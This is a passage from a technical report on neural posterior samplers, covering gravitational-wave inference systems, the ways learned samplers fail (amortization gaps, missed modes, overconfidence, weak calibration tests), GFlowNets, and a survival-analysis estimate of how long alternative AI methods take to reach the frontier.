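Across 42 mergers, the median efficiency was 10.9% with one physical model of the signal and 4.4% with a slower, more elaborate one. With 100,000 samples per event, those medians still give 10,900 and 4,400 effective samples. Efficiency dropped to 0.4% or less for a signal that overlapped a burst of detector noise, and to about 0.001% for data that contained such a burst but no signal.

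The correction reduces the speed advantage because every weight requires a simulated signal. On 64 processor cores, it took up to an hour per event with the faster model and about ten hours with the slower one, for which a standard sampler would have needed several months. The weights can be computed independently, so adding processors shortens the run time.

The answer can be wrong even when efficiency is high, because the weights can't reveal a probable region that the network never samples. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026), a review, therefore says that the correction's value depends on whether the network's samples cover the posterior and whether there are enough effective samples.

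The likelihood itself can also be wrong. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), which describes the methods behind the latest gravitational-wave catalog from the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, reports a mistake in the likelihood that several standard programs had used for years. The mistake effectively raised the likelihood to a power, up to 1.14 in the first three observing runs, which made the posteriors slightly too narrow, much like cold posteriors. The collaborations found only small differences in the results, but a network corrected with that likelihood would have inherited the mistake.

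### Neutron stars

Speed matters most when neutron stars merge, because the collision can also produce light, which telescopes have to find before it fades. After a merger in August 2017, astronomers took 11 hours to identify the source. But the gravitational-wave signals from these mergers last for hundreds of seconds, and DINGO became unreliable for signals longer than about 16 seconds.

*Real-time inference for binary neutron star mergers using machine learning* (Dax, Green and colleagues, Nature, 2025) used physics to get around this. A neutron star signal rises in frequency in a way that depends mostly on one combination of the two masses, the chirp mass. The system roughly estimates the chirp mass, removes the predicted rise from the data, and stores the rest at a lower resolution, which shrinks the data about a hundredfold.

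The new version estimates all 17 parameters in about one second, including the importance-sampling correction, though preparing the data can add delay. The best conventional method of comparable accuracy takes six minutes to locate the source and two hours to estimate all the parameters. BAYESTAR, the approximate program behind most public alerts, also takes seconds, but its search areas were typically larger; the new version's were about 30% smaller. The new version can also analyze a partial signal before the stars collide.

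The system's average sample efficiency was 31% on the only two neutron star mergers available, and the rest of the evidence comes largely from simulations. Astronomers have had little opportunity to use the system since then because none of the significant new candidates in *GWTC-5.0* involves a neutron star.

### Routine use and demonstrations

The first learned posterior to enter routine use in this field was AMPLFI, which is less ambitious than DINGO. It follows the same general approach but estimates only eight parameters, and it is meant to show astronomers quickly where to look. *Rapid Likelihood Free Inference of Compact Binary Coalescences using Accelerated Hardware* (2024) introduced AMPLFI and reported preliminary tests in which going from incoming data to a sky map took about six seconds. Marx and colleagues report that by August 2025 it was running in production and had contributed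 to several public alerts. That was about a year after the first AMPLFI paper and four years after DINGO.

Most of the work between the 2024 and 2025 versions went into making the network dependable. The 2024 version was trained on less than a day of noise. The 2025 version was trained on about two months of real detector noise, and its sky maps were still well calibrated on data recorded 11 weeks after the training period. On 1,233 simulated mergers, it located sources about as accurately as BAYESTAR.

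AMPLFI didn't have to be more accurate than BAYESTAR, the established method, because it filled a gap in the pipeline. It was designed to accompany Aframe, a neural network that searches for signals but doesn't produce the inputs that BAYESTAR needs. Without such a gap, equal accuracy would normally be a weak reason to replace a program that works.

Its use is also narrow, because the 2025 version handles only black hole mergers, which are less likely to produce light than mergers involving neutron stars. Marx and colleagues don't include a likelihood correction in their steps for making a sky map, and on some real events the network found one peak where the standard analysis had found two.

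The collaborations still rely on conventional methods for the official catalog, where accuracy matters more than speed. They analyzed the new candidates in *GWTC-5.0* with Bilby, a standard sampling package, and RIFT, another conventional program. DINGO, published five years earlier, appears in the catalog's methods as a "new machine-learning based pipeline" for cross-checking results.

Other projects are still demonstrations. *Identification and characterization of distorted gravitational waves by lensing using deep learning* (2025) adapts DINGO to signals distorted by another object's gravity on their way to Earth. In one simulated example, the adapted DINGO took about 40 seconds to calculate a base-10 log evidence ratio of 18.9 in favor of lensing, compared with 19.0 from Bilby. *Rapid Multiparameter Gravitational-Wave Tests of General Relativity with Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026)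 extends the approach to 21 parameters in order to look for departures from general relativity.

Pinchbeck, Thrane and colleagues (2026), in *BilbyFlow*, bring neural posterior estimation into Bilby itself, which could make it easier for other astronomers to adopt. They tested it on 38 past high-mass events and counted a result as reliable if its sample efficiency was above 1%. It met that standard on 29 events, taking between three minutes and an hour and a half, and fell short on the other nine, almost a quarter of the total.

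| System | Published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DINGO | 2021, with correction in 2022 | Cross-check for the official catalog by May 2026 |
| AMPLFI | 2024 | In production for public alerts by August 2025 |
| DINGO for neutron stars | 2025 | Demonstration on two real mergers and many simulated ones |
| DINGO for lensing | 2025 | Demonstration on simulated signals |
| BilbyFlow | 2026 | New software, tested on 38 past events |

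### Why the conditions were favorable

Gravitational-wave astronomers already had a simulator they trusted before they had a neural network. Their signal models come from Einstein's equations, and two detailed models mostly gave similar answers for the same event. They had only 15 to 21 unknowns to infer, whereas even a small neural network has thousands of weights. They could also spread the computation needed for training over hundreds of similar events.

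Above all, they could check an answer in two ways, by comparing the network with a slow but established sampler and by reweighting its samples with the likelihood. An epidemiologist who can't compute the likelihood has no exact sampler to compare with and no formula for the weights. Tests on simulated outbreaks would show whether the network has learned the simulator, but not whether the simulator resembles a real epidemic.

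This check conflicts somewhat with one of the method's main advantages, which is that a network can learn the true character of detector noise by training on recordings, as AMPLFI does. Real detector noise isn't perfectly Gaussian, and nobody has an exact formula for it. Correcting the samples with the usual Gaussian likelihood would repair the network's errors but also bring back the simplified noise model that the recordings were meant to replace.

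### Toward more general networks

Each of these networks works only for the kind of problem it was trained on. The 2021 version of DINGO needed separate networks for nearby and distant sources, and AMPLFI has one network for two detectors and another for three. A new signal model generally requires new simulations and more training.

Developers have started to make single networks more flexible. The neutron star version of DINGO trains on many narrow priors, each centered on a different chirp mass, and receives the choice of prior as an input. A user can then select the prior that suits an event without retraining the network. Training also includes signals with some frequencies hidden, so the same network can analyze a merger still in progress. *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (2025) applies transformers to the same field.

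A foundation model for scientific inference would accept data from a simulator it wasn't trained on, as TabPFN accepts an unfamiliar table. The gravitational-wave systems in routine use aren't designed to do this. They gained their speed and accuracy by specializing, and the neutron star version did so by building in even more physics than its predecessor.

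## When do learned posterior samplers go wrong?

A trained network returns an answer for any data, whether or not the answer is close to the posterior. Users without the gravitational-wave astronomers' ways of checking an answer need to know how these networks tend to fail.

### The amortization gap

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated two sources of error. A variational autoencoder contains an encoder, a network that takes an image $x$ and outputs an approximate posterior $q$, often a diagonal Gaussian, over the image's hidden code. The evidence lower bound $\mathcal{L}[q]$ is less than the true log-probability of the image, $\log p(x)$, unless $q$ is exactly right. Let $q^*$ be the best Gaussian for this particular image, which an optimizer can find by working on that image alone. The total error is then

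$$\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q] = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

The approximation gap arises because no Gaussian matches the posterior exactly. The amortization gap arises because a single encoder produces the Gaussian for every image and doesn't find the best one for each.

Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps on training images, for encoders that output a diagonal Gaussian and for ones that output a more flexible distribution. The table gives the gaps in nats, a unit of log-probability. One nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

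| Images | Gaussian: approximation gap | Gaussian: amortization gap | Flexible: approximation gap | Flexible: amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On the photographs, the flexible distribution almost eliminated the approximation gap, but the amortization gap made up 96% of the remaining error. The approximation gap is small partly because the rest of the autoencoder adapts to the encoder, learning codes whose posteriors have a shape the encoder can output. A scientific simulator can't adapt like this, so its approximation gap may be larger.

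A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on clothing images from 4.22 to 3.09 nats, but it also overfitted, so its posteriors for new images were worse than those of a smaller encoder with a flexible distribution. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) proposes limiting the encoder's capacity. Overfitting is less of a problem when a simulator can keep producing new examples, but it can be severe if the simulator is slow and the examples run out. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, explain that each simulated observation comes with only one set of parameters. A network that memorizes these pairs will output a single point instead of a spread.

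Another remedy is to start from the network's answer and optimize it further for the case at hand. This directly addresses the amortization gap but gives up some of the speed.

### Mode coverage

A sampler can also miss a whole cluster of probable hypotheses. Whether training discourages this depends on the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. With $p$ for the posterior and $q$ for the network's approximation, the two directions are

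$$\text{forward: } \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log\frac{p}{q}\right], \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{q}{p}\right].$$

The forward divergence averages over hypotheses sampled from the posterior $p$, so it becomes infinite if the network's distribution $q$ gives no probability to a region where $p$ has some. The reverse divergence averages over hypotheses sampled from $q$ instead, so a region the network never samples contributes nothing.

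Suppose the hypotheses about a proposed action fall into two clusters. The reassuring cluster has a posterior weight of 0.7 and gives a 0.01 probability of harm, while the alarming cluster has a weight of 0.3 and gives a probability of 0.9. The true risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.277. The table shows what happens if a sampler represents each cluster perfectly but gives the alarming one too little weight.

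| Weight on the alarming cluster | Estimated risk | Reverse divergence (nats) | Forward divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27.7% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9.9% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | 0.35 | 1.46 |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.36 | Infinite |

Missing the alarming cluster completely adds only log(1/0.7) = 0.36 nats to the reverse divergence. A harmless error can add more. If the hypotheses have 50 parameters and the sampler covers both clusters but makes each one 10% too narrow in every direction, the reverse divergence is about 0.52 nats. Minimizing the reverse divergence would therefore favor the sampler that misses the alarming cluster, even though it underestimates the risk by a factor of 28.

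Training with the reverse divergence also draws its examples from the network itself, so a network that never samples the alarming cluster gets no signal that the cluster exists. Ordinary variational inference uses the reverse divergence, while neural posterior estimation and prior-fitted networks use the forward divergence. Their simulators draw hypotheses from the prior, so both clusters appear in the training data in the right proportions.

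If the network can output only a single Gaussian, the best fit under the forward divergence covers both clusters and puts probability on the empty space between them. Training also gives little weight to rare events, which Dax and colleagues point out are sometimes the ones scientists care about most.

### Overconfidence in simulation-based inference

The forward divergence doesn't prevent overconfidence in practice. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested the main methods on seven problems, including an epidemic, competing predators and prey, and gravitational waves. They measured expected coverage, which is how often, in simulated cases, a region that should contain the true parameters with, say, 95% probability actually contains them. Coverage below 95% means the posteriors are overconfident.

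Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. The budgets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. Small budgets tended to make overconfidence worse, but large budgets did not always prevent it. Averaging five networks gave higher coverage than a typical single network, though the ensembles could still be overconfident.

Hermans and colleagues also tested sequential methods, which concentrate their simulations on one observation. These were often more overconfident than amortized networks. If an early estimate wrongly excludes some parameters, later rounds don't simulate them, so the method may never correct the mistake. Sequential methods are also harder to check because every test case needs new simulations and training. Testing one took about 2,800 days of processor time on average, compared with 200 for an amortized method.

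They consider overconfidence much worse than underconfidence, because a posterior that is too narrow can rule out the truth, while one that is too wide only fails to rule out some falsehoods. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which revisits the study, still recommends avoiding overconfidence as far as possible, since perfect posteriors can't be achieved. Newer methods haven't eliminated the problem. Using 30,000 simulations per task, *OneFlowSBI* (2026) reports good calibration on most tasks but clear overconfidence on one.

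### What calibration tests miss

The standard test is simulation-based calibration, which *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) sets out. It works as follows:

1. Draw a parameter from the prior and simulate data with it.
2. Give the data to the network and draw, for example, 99 samples from its posterior.
3. Count how many of the samples are smaller than the true parameter. This number is the rank.
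4. Repeat for many simulated datasets and plot the ranks.

If the posteriors are correct, every rank from 0 to 99 is equally common. If the ranks cluster at both ends, the posteriors are too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, the posteriors are too wide.

However, a network that ignores the data and always outputs the prior passes this test, because the true parameters were drawn from the prior. *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) calls this a realistic way for such methods to fail. *Amortized Inference for Sampling Distributions Where the Bootstrap Fails* (2026) recommends checking whether the network's intervals widen and narrow with the correct ones, and how the network responds to pure noise.

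Errors can also cancel out when results are averaged across datasets. If 90% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time for half the datasets and 100% of the time for the other half, the average is exactly 90%. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, describes local tests for errors at a particular observation.

Rare failures are hard to see in an average. Suppose a sampler misses the alarming cluster on one dataset in 100 and is perfect on the rest. Its 95% regions contain the truth about 66.5% of the time on the bad datasets, which lowers overall coverage by less than 0.3 percentage points. With 1,000 test cases, measured coverage varies by about 0.7 points from chance alone.

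In *Coverage is not enough*, Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026) found a failure of this general kind in cosmology. They used a network to estimate how far the early universe departed from a Gaussian pattern, based on two summaries of how matter clusters. The network passed the coverage tests. They then compared it with a conventional method that assumes a Gaussian likelihood, on 1,000 simulated universes that all had the same true value. Using both summaries together should usually narrow the posterior. The combined posterior was at least as narrow as either separate one in 84.3% of cases with the conventional method, but in only 6.7% with the network.

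The conventional method isn't a perfect reference, because one of the summaries isn't really Gaussian. The network also had only 1,000 simulations for training and validation. But the network did much better when Alokda and colleagues added a third summary, so a shortage of simulations or too many inputs can't easily explain the result. The error was on the cautious side, but it still wasted much of the data.

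### Other checks

Importance weighting, the correction that DINGO uses, can't restore a missing cluster. If the samples all come from the reassuring cluster and together represent it perfectly, their weights are equal, so the sample efficiency is 100% and the estimated risk is still 1%.

Dax and colleagues consider such a clean miss unlikely after training with the forward divergence. They argue that on unfamiliar data the whole estimate should deteriorate, which would lower the efficiency. This is a good reason to trust high efficiency in a network like DINGO, but it doesn't apply to a sampler trained with the reverse divergence. When researchers have no likelihood for calculating the weights, they can train a classifier to distinguish the network's samples from the true parameters in simulated cases. If the classifier succeeds, the posterior is wrong somewhere, though failure could just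 mean that the classifier is weak.

A posterior predictive check draws parameters from the network's posterior for the real data, runs the simulator with them, and compares the results with the real data. It is one of the few checks that can reveal a bad simulator. But a failed check doesn't show whether the simulator or the network caused the failure. A sampler that has missed a cluster of hypotheses can also pass, since the ones it found may explain the data well.

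### Wrong simulators and wrong priors

Suppose a thermometer reads two degrees too high, and a scientist's simulator includes the thermometer's random error of one degree but not its bias. With a broad prior and 100 readings, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, so the true temperature is 20 standard deviations from its center. After 10,000 readings, it is 200 standard deviations away. A network that computed this posterior perfectly would pass every calibration test on data from the same simulator.

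The scientist could add the unknown bias to the simulator as another parameter to infer, but only after suspecting that it exists. If the real data look unlike anything an amortized network saw in training, its output can also be far from even the simulator's own posterior. Dax and colleagues note that likelihood-based methods can be more robust here. They consider wrong simulators and the lack of a universal test major obstacles to scientific use.

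The prior can also cause errors that a better sampler won't correct. If both clusters explain the data equally well, their posterior weights equal their prior weights. Giving the alarming cluster a prior weight of 0.03 instead of 0.3 then lowers the estimated risk from 27.7% to 3.7%. Deliberately broad priors cause a different problem, in simulation-based calibration. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) observes that statisticians often choose priors wider than they think necessary, so many of the test cases come from parameter values that nobody expects.

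Simeone and Romano review a partial remedy called generalized Bayesian inference. It replaces the likelihood with a loss function and adds a factor $\lambda$ that controls the influence of the data:

$$q(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\,\exp\bigl(-\lambda\, n\, L(\theta, D)\bigr).$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations and $L$ is the average loss. With the usual log loss and $\lambda = 1$, this is the ordinary posterior. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.1 for the 100 thermometer readings increases the standard deviation to 0.32 degrees. The truth is then about six standard deviations from the center instead of 20, which is still badly wrong. A loss that gives less weight to outliers can help with occasional faulty readings, but not with a bias that affects every reading.

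### GFlowNets

For some problems, researchers have no simulator to supply hypotheses from the prior and can only score a given hypothesis. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Yoshua Bengio helped invent in 2021, are meant for these problems. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, for example by adding one arrow at a time to a graph. Training aims to make the probability of each finished object $x$ proportional to its score $R(x)$. If the score is the prior times the likelihood, the network samples from the posterior without computing the constant $p(D)$. The Scientist AI's Explainer has a similar task.

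One common training objective, trajectory balance, compares two ways of calculating the probability of a path $\tau$ from the empty starting state $s_0$ to the finished object $s_n = x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau) = \left(\log \frac{Z\,\prod_{t=1}^{n} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1})}{R(x)\,\prod_{t=1}^{n} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)}\right)^2.$$

$P_F$ is the policy that chooses each step, $P_B$ gives probabilities for undoing the steps, and $Z$ is a learned constant. If the loss is zero on every path, the product of each path's $P_F$ terms equals $R(x)/Z$ times the product of its $P_B$ terms. The $P_B$ products sum to one over all the paths that lead to $x$, so the policy produces $x$ with probability $R(x)/Z$, as intended.

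The words "every path" are important. Suppose the two clusters are single objects, each one step from the start, with a score of 7 for the reassuring object and 3 for the alarming one. The correct solution has $Z = 10$ and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. But if $Z$ is 7 and the policy chooses the reassuring object almost every time, the loss on that path is practically zero. If the policy gave the alarming object a probability of one in a million, the loss on its path would be about 168, but the policy would take that path only about once in a million attempts. When a GFlowNet learns only from its own samples, its average gradient matches that of the reverse divergence.

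Trajectory balance also works on paths from other sources, which is its main advantage here. Developers can add random steps, revisit high-scoring objects, or start from known examples. These techniques make training more likely to find separate clusters, but don't guarantee it.

Causal graphs were an early application of learned posterior samplers. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) trained a GFlowNet to add arrows between variables without creating a cycle. Five variables allow 29,281 possible graphs, few enough to compute the exact posterior, and the GFlowNet came close to it. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, which makes a complete check against the exact posterior impractical. The method also needed a new training run for each dataset.

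*Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2024) applied GFlowNets to reasoning. It treated the text between a question and its answer as a hidden variable, and fine-tuned a language model to sample reasoning in proportion to the probability the original model assigns to the question, reasoning and answer together. This worked better than supervised fine-tuning when there were few labeled examples. But the target is a posterior under the original model, so if that model assigns a high probability to a fallacious argument, even a perfect sampler will produce it often.

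The method has since scaled to larger models. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) uses many processors to search for high-scoring text while others train the policy. *FlowRL* (2025) used a related objective on language models with up to 32 billion weights, and reported better average results in mathematics and more varied solutions than two standard methods that maximize reward. These results are encouraging for scaling but are weaker evidence about mode coverage, because a model can produce varied solutions and still miss an important cluster, and nobody can list all possible chains of reasoning to check.

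### Which failures shrink with more computation?

The amortization gap should shrink with larger networks and more simulations, if the simulator can keep supplying new examples. Developers can also reduce it by using more computation for each answer. The approximation gap shrinks when the network can output more flexible distributions, which also takes computation. Overconfidence caused by too few simulations often decreases as more are added, although Hermans and colleagues found exceptions.

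More computation improves testing only up to a point. For the sampler that fails on one dataset in 100, a coverage test would need about 23,000 cases before the drop in coverage was twice the random variation. An amortized network can easily process that many if the simulator is fast. But if the sampler fails on one dataset in 10,000, the drop is 100 times smaller, so the test needs 10,000 times as many cases, or about 230 million.

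Missed clusters are harder to fix when the network learns from its own samples. More training of the same kind does little, because the loss is already close to zero. More computation helps if developers use it for exploration, but the number of hypotheses can grow much faster than the available computation, as it does with causal graphs.

If the simulator or prior is wrong, more computation only brings the network closer to the wrong posterior. Faster computers let scientists run more detailed simulators, but someone still has to notice what the old simulator left out.

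## How long do alternative methods take to reach the frontier?

Some of these problems may take years to solve. Forecasters often estimate such delays from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. The cases here are ten methods that began as alternatives to the standard way of building AI systems. Each delay is measured from the first paper that presents the method in recognizably modern form until the method takes first place on a main benchmark in its field or one of the best systems of the day uses it.

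### Ten methods and their dates

Five of the ten methods have reached the frontier. Convolutional networks scan an image for small patterns. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal memory as they go. Transformers compare every item in a sequence with every other. Diffusion models start from noise and refine it into a picture over many passes. A sparse mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but runs only a few for each token.

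| Method | Start | Arrival | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | 2012, won the ImageNet contest | 23 |
| LSTMs | 1997 | 2013, best result on the TIMIT speech benchmark | 16 |
| Transformers | 2017 | 2017, best translation results | Under 1 |
| Diffusion image models | 2015 | 2021, best results in generating ImageNet pictures | 6 |
| Sparse mixture-of-experts | 2017 | 2024, used in Google's Gemini 1.5 | 7 |
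| State-space models and hybrids | 2021 | Not yet | Over 5 |
| Diffusion language models | 2021 | Not yet | Over 5 |
| Capsule networks | 2017 | Not yet | Over 9 |
| Spiking networks | 1997 | Not yet | Over 29 |
| Bayesian neural networks | 1992 | Not yet | Over 34 |

State-space models are the closest to reaching the frontier. They keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing each new token with all of them. Developers usually combine them with ordinary attention layers, which do make that comparison. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) presents a hybrid with 550 billion weights that is about as accurate as other leading open models and generates text up to 5.9 times as fast. However, NVIDIA ran the other models on different software, which may explain part of the speed difference.

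The larger Kimi K3 uses a related technique, Kimi Delta Attention. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes it as a finer-grained version of Gated DeltaNet, which researchers developed from a state-space model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance. The table therefore lists hybrids as unfinished, although a leading closed model could be a hybrid without outsiders knowing.

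Diffusion language models apply the idea behind diffusion image models to text. The Decoder reports in *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* that DiffusionGemma runs about three and a half times as fast as an ordinary model of the same size but does worse on every quality test. Inception's September 2026 announcement, *Introducing Mercury 2.5*, calls its model the most capable diffusion language model and compares it with cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, not with flagships.

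Capsule networks group neurons into bundles that record an object's position and orientation as well as its presence. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that nobody had scaled the original design to reasonably large datasets. It finds that the training signal fades as it passes through the network, so many capsules never learn anything. Hooker blamed unsuitable chips for capsules' trouble, but a better chip wouldn't fix the fading signal. Researchers still use capsules on small problems. For example, *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) tests a capsule network on 10,639 pictures in 19 classes.

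Spiking networks exchange brief pulses, roughly as brain cells do, and can save energy on special chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies SpikeGPT as the first language model to generate text with spikes alone. SpikeGPT's two versions have only 46 million and 216 million weights. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) is one of the latest projects working on larger models.

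### A survival estimate

The five methods that arrived have a median delay of 7 years. Using that figure would be like estimating how long patients survive by looking only at the ones who died. Capsule networks have gone nine years without arriving, so their delay must be longer than nine years, though nobody knows by how much. Statisticians call such cases censored. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical research, takes them into account:

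$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $S(t)$ is the estimated share of methods that have not arrived after $t$ years. At each delay $t_i$ in the data, $d_i$ is the number of methods that arrived and $n_i$ is the number that had waited at least that long. A censored method counts in $n_i$ for as long as it has been waiting, and then drops out. The two methods from 2021 drop out after five years, which leaves seven in the calculation at year six.

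| Delay | Methods still in the calculation | Arrival | Share that has not arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 10 | Transformers | 90% |
| 6 years | 7 | Diffusion image models | 77% |
| 7 years | 6 | Sparse mixture-of-experts | 64% |
| 16 years | 4 | LSTMs | 48% |
| 23 years | 3 | Convolutional networks | 32% |

The estimated median time to reach the frontier is 16 years, more than twice the median for successes alone. About 36% of methods reach it within ten years and 68% within 25. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only ten cases. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the median starts at 6 years and has no upper limit.

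The estimate is also sensitive to the choice of cases and dates.

| Change | Estimated median |
|---|---|
| No change | 16 years |
| Leave out Bayesian neural networks | 16 years |
| Leave out transformers | 23 years |
| Leave out LSTMs | 23 years |
| Assume capsule networks will never arrive | 23 years |
| Start mixture-of-experts in 1991 | 23 years |
| Count LSTMs from 2009, when they won handwriting contests | 12 years |
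| Count state-space hybrids as having arrived in 2026 | 16 years |
| Add TabPFN (2021 to 2025) | 16 years |
| Add TabPFN, and count hybrids and diffusion language models as having arrived | 7 years |
| Use only methods introduced since 2015 | 7 years |

Leaving out Bayesian neural networks doesn't change the median. This check is important because predicting the fate of Bayesian methods from their own record would be circular. The row on capsule networks tests the estimator's assumption that unfinished methods have the same prospects as the others had at the same age. That assumption is too generous to capsules if Mitterreiter and colleagues are right that they most likely can't scale.

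### Published studies of similar delays

Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* counts the years between an algorithm's publication and the breakthrough that used it. Its six cases run from speech recognition in 1994 to Atari games in 2015, with delays of 10 to 25 years and an average of about 18. The average is close to the survival estimate partly by coincidence. The essay includes only successes, which should make the average too short, but it also traces each system back to an early precursor, which makes the average longer. For example, it dates the algorithm behind IBM's Watson to the mixture-of-experts work of 1991.

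The essay also finds that the breakthroughs came, on average, less than three years after the release of the datasets they relied on. It suggests that a shortage of data, not algorithms, may have held the field back. That is plausible for convolutional networks, which had to wait for ImageNet. But researchers generally prefer new datasets, so most breakthroughs would use a recent one even if data had never been the obstacle.

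Once a method has had its first big win, it can spread much faster. *Citations Are Late* (2026) follows computer vision papers from 2010 to 2019, when convolutional networks replaced hand-designed image features. The share of papers using the old features fell from 45% to 1%, while the share using deep convolutional networks rose from zero to about 79%. It took 23 years for convolutional networks to get their first big win, but only seven more for them to dominate the field. An older study of mainframe computers from 1968 to 1983, *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?*, likewise found that average practice was never more than six or seven years behind the best.

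Studies in other fields tend to measure easier goals. For dementia research, *Machine Learning to Promote Translational Research* (2024) reports an average delay of 4.3 years from a paper's publication to its first citation in a patent and 6.6 years to its first citation in a clinical trial, with standard deviations about as large as the averages. Papers that are never cited in a patent have no delay to measure, so these averages have the same weakness as Edge's.

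### What the fast cases had in common

Methods seem to arrive sooner when developers can keep most of their existing training recipe. Transformers use ordinary gradient descent and large matrix products, which suited the available chips. Sparse mixture-of-experts requires changing only one kind of layer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), for example, describes replacing the standard feed-forward layers of an earlier hybrid with sparse ones. Spiking networks require much larger changes. Their neurons signal in pulses that are either on or off, which leaves gradient descent no useful slope to follow, so researchers have to substitute an artificial one. Researchers can instead convert a trained ordinary network, but the result typically needs many time steps for each answer, which makes it slow.

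An early win on a measure that people already care about also helps. Transformers had one in their first paper. Diffusion language models win on speed, which matters for voice assistants and for the many small tasks inside a coding tool. Inception reports customers in both markets. Developers of flagship models care more about quality, so speed matters less to them. Proponents of Bayesian neural networks had the harder task of persuading people to value a new measure.

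The last feature is spending. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its tests of the key innovations on small models account for less than a factor of ten. A summary of the paper, *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, attributes most of the gains to innovations whose advantage grows with compute. A university group could therefore test a valuable method on small models and see almost no benefit. Gains on small models can also disappear in larger ones, so IVON's small gains on GPT-2 might not survive in a model a thousand times as large.

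A shortage of large experiments can distort a method's reputation, as happened with diffusion language models. A widely cited 2025 study found that they needed about 16 times as much training compute as ordinary language models to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to check this in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. They got a similar multiple, 17.8, with the old scoring method, which tests models on filling in words in random order. Diffusion language models don't generate text that way, and scoring the same models in the order they do use lowered the multiple to 12.8.

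The rest of the improvement came from design changes. Newer diffusion models write text one block at a time and refine only the words within each block. With a more efficient architecture, the multiple was 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 for blocks of four. Smaller blocks also make the model more like an ordinary one, which in effect uses blocks of one token.

Needing even three times the compute is a serious handicap. If an ordinary training run costs $100 million, a diffusion model that predicts text equally well would cost $300 million, assuming the ratio holds at that scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer, have raised training efficiency by about 30% a year since 2018. At that rate, making up a factor of three would take about four years and making up a factor of 12.8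 would take almost ten, and ordinary models would be improving in the meantime.

These three features are only suggestive, because it is easy to find patterns in ten cases when one already knows how they turned out. Capsule networks had a famous inventor, Geoffrey Hinton, and were trained by gradient descent, yet they never reached the frontier. Spending can also result from success, since investors fund methods that already look promising.

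### How far to trust the estimate

Survivorship bias remains even with the unfinished methods included. People remember capsule networks because Hinton proposed them, but most failed ideas are too obscure to appear in a table like this one. Adding just three methods that have gone 30 years without reaching the frontier would leave the estimate without a median, because more than half of the methods would still not have reached it after 23 years, the longest delay recorded for any method that did.

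The sample is also biased in the opposite direction, because it leaves out methods that caught on quickly. Dropout, batch normalization and residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it, all reached leading image classifiers within a year of publication. People don't generally think of them as alternatives to deep learning because they became part of it so quickly. Adding all three to the ten cases lowers the median to 7 years. The estimate for a new method therefore depends heavily on whether it is more like a replacement for the standard approach or a component of it, and people often can't tell which until afterwards.

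Start dates are also open to dispute. Diffusion image models took six years to reach the frontier counting from the 2015 paper that introduced the idea, but only one year counting from the 2020 paper that made the images good. Counting from the later paper can be misleading because it leaves out the time spent solving the main problem. A forecaster looking at a new method doesn't know whether its main problem has been solved yet.

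Research may also move faster now than in the 1990s, because there are more researchers, they share code, and they have far more computing power. The median of 7 years for methods introduced since 2015 is consistent with this, but it rests on six methods, only three of which have reached the frontier. AI systems could shorten the delays further by doing some of the engineering. Moonshot AI writes that an early version of Kimi K3 did most of its team's work on optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that make a model run efficiently on a chip. Unusual methods often lack good kernels, so making kernels easier to write should help them more than it helps the standard approach. It wouldn't help a method like capsule networks if the difficulty lies in the idea itself.

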